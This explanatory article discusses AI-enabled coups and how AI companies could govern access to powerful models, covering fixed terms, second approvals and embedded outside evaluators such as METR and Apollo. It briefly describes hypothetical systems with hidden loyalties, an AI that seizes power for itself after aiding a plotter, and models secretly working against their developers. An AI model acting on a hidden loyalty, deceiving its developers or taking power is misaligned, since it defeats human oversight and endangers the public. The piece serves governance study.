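- The head of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup.
- Senior people in an AI project or a government could keep for themselves systems that are far better than humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

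The third route is closest to the decisions about Astra. Suppose one executive can use a system that breaks into almost any network, while the government's own security agencies have only last year's model. He could read officials' messages, find out who might oppose him and plan around them. None of his employees would have to agree to help, and few might know about it.

This argument is about what future systems might make possible, and Astra is not one of them. OpenAI's "Critical" rating concerns cyberattacks, which are only part of what a coup would take. The argument also depends on one group getting well ahead. If three companies have similar systems, a government threatened by one can turn to the other two for help. According to Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson had worked on how quickly AI might improve before he turned to coups. The subjects are connected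 because a company whose models rapidly improve themselves might leave its rivals behind before anyone outside noticed.

Readers of the version on LessWrong also asked whether the AI would hand over the power it had seized. If it did, that would suggest its developers had made it obedient. But one commenter pointed out that a plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. An AI with its own aims could then take power for itself. The plotter would be a principal with almost no way to supervise a very capable agent.

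If Davidson and his colleagues are right, the people to watch are chief executives, senior officials and anyone else who can use a model before its release. A team that serves outside customers may even make a coup less likely by spreading the capability. Davidson and his colleagues recommended sharing advanced systems with several independent groups. OpenAI's use of alpha testers is a small step in that direction, although OpenAI chooses the testers.

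### Fixed terms and second approvals

An AI company could copy the commanders' three-year terms by regularly reassigning the employees who decide which governments and companies get special access. None of the leading developers seems to have announced such a rule. One drawback is that a new employee might take months to learn which customers are trustworthy. The rule also wouldn't limit a chief executive, who has no such fixed term and seems to have gained more influence than any deployment team.

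Requiring a second approval is more common. In 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as its models become more capable, though the company wrote that policy itself.

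A board committee could still get involved too late, as the State Department can with military aid, if a sales team had already promised a model to important customers. A committee that can delay a release also may not be able to decide who gets special access afterwards. To control that access, a company could require someone outside the sales team to approve each exemption, and keep a record of the reasons.

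### Outside evaluators

Developers took the most action on outside reporting. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed the practices it claimed, including its deployment practices.

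By mid-October six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that the company was developing:

| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
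| Second | More information | Findings without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third, used by METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Similar to the second level |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted text. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started at the first level. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. The two companies also choose their evaluators, which worries some experts. Military commanders don't choose the senators who question them at hearings, and would probably get easier questions if they did.

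On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to have six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Before publishing anything it learns from a conversation with an employee, Apollo must confirm it independently or get OpenAI's formal confirmation.

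In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised. Apollo's four-month term supports this criticism. The military limits how long a commander can stay, but here the time limit applies to the outside evaluators rather than the people they evaluate. OpenAI called this a first phase, so later agreements may last longer.

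Employees can also report problems if they are free to talk. In 2024 OpenAI removed clauses that had required employees to keep silent and had let the company take back their stock options. Altman said he wanted people to feel comfortable raising concerns. Being free to talk could matter a great deal for decisions about customers, because a colleague may be the first to notice that someone is doing favours for a particular government.

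The outside evaluators are less likely to notice. OpenAI's first agreements focus on training and the company's internal use of models, and METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see customer data. METR might discover that a model had tried to deceive its developers, but it would have much more trouble learning that a deployment team had given one ministry better access than another.
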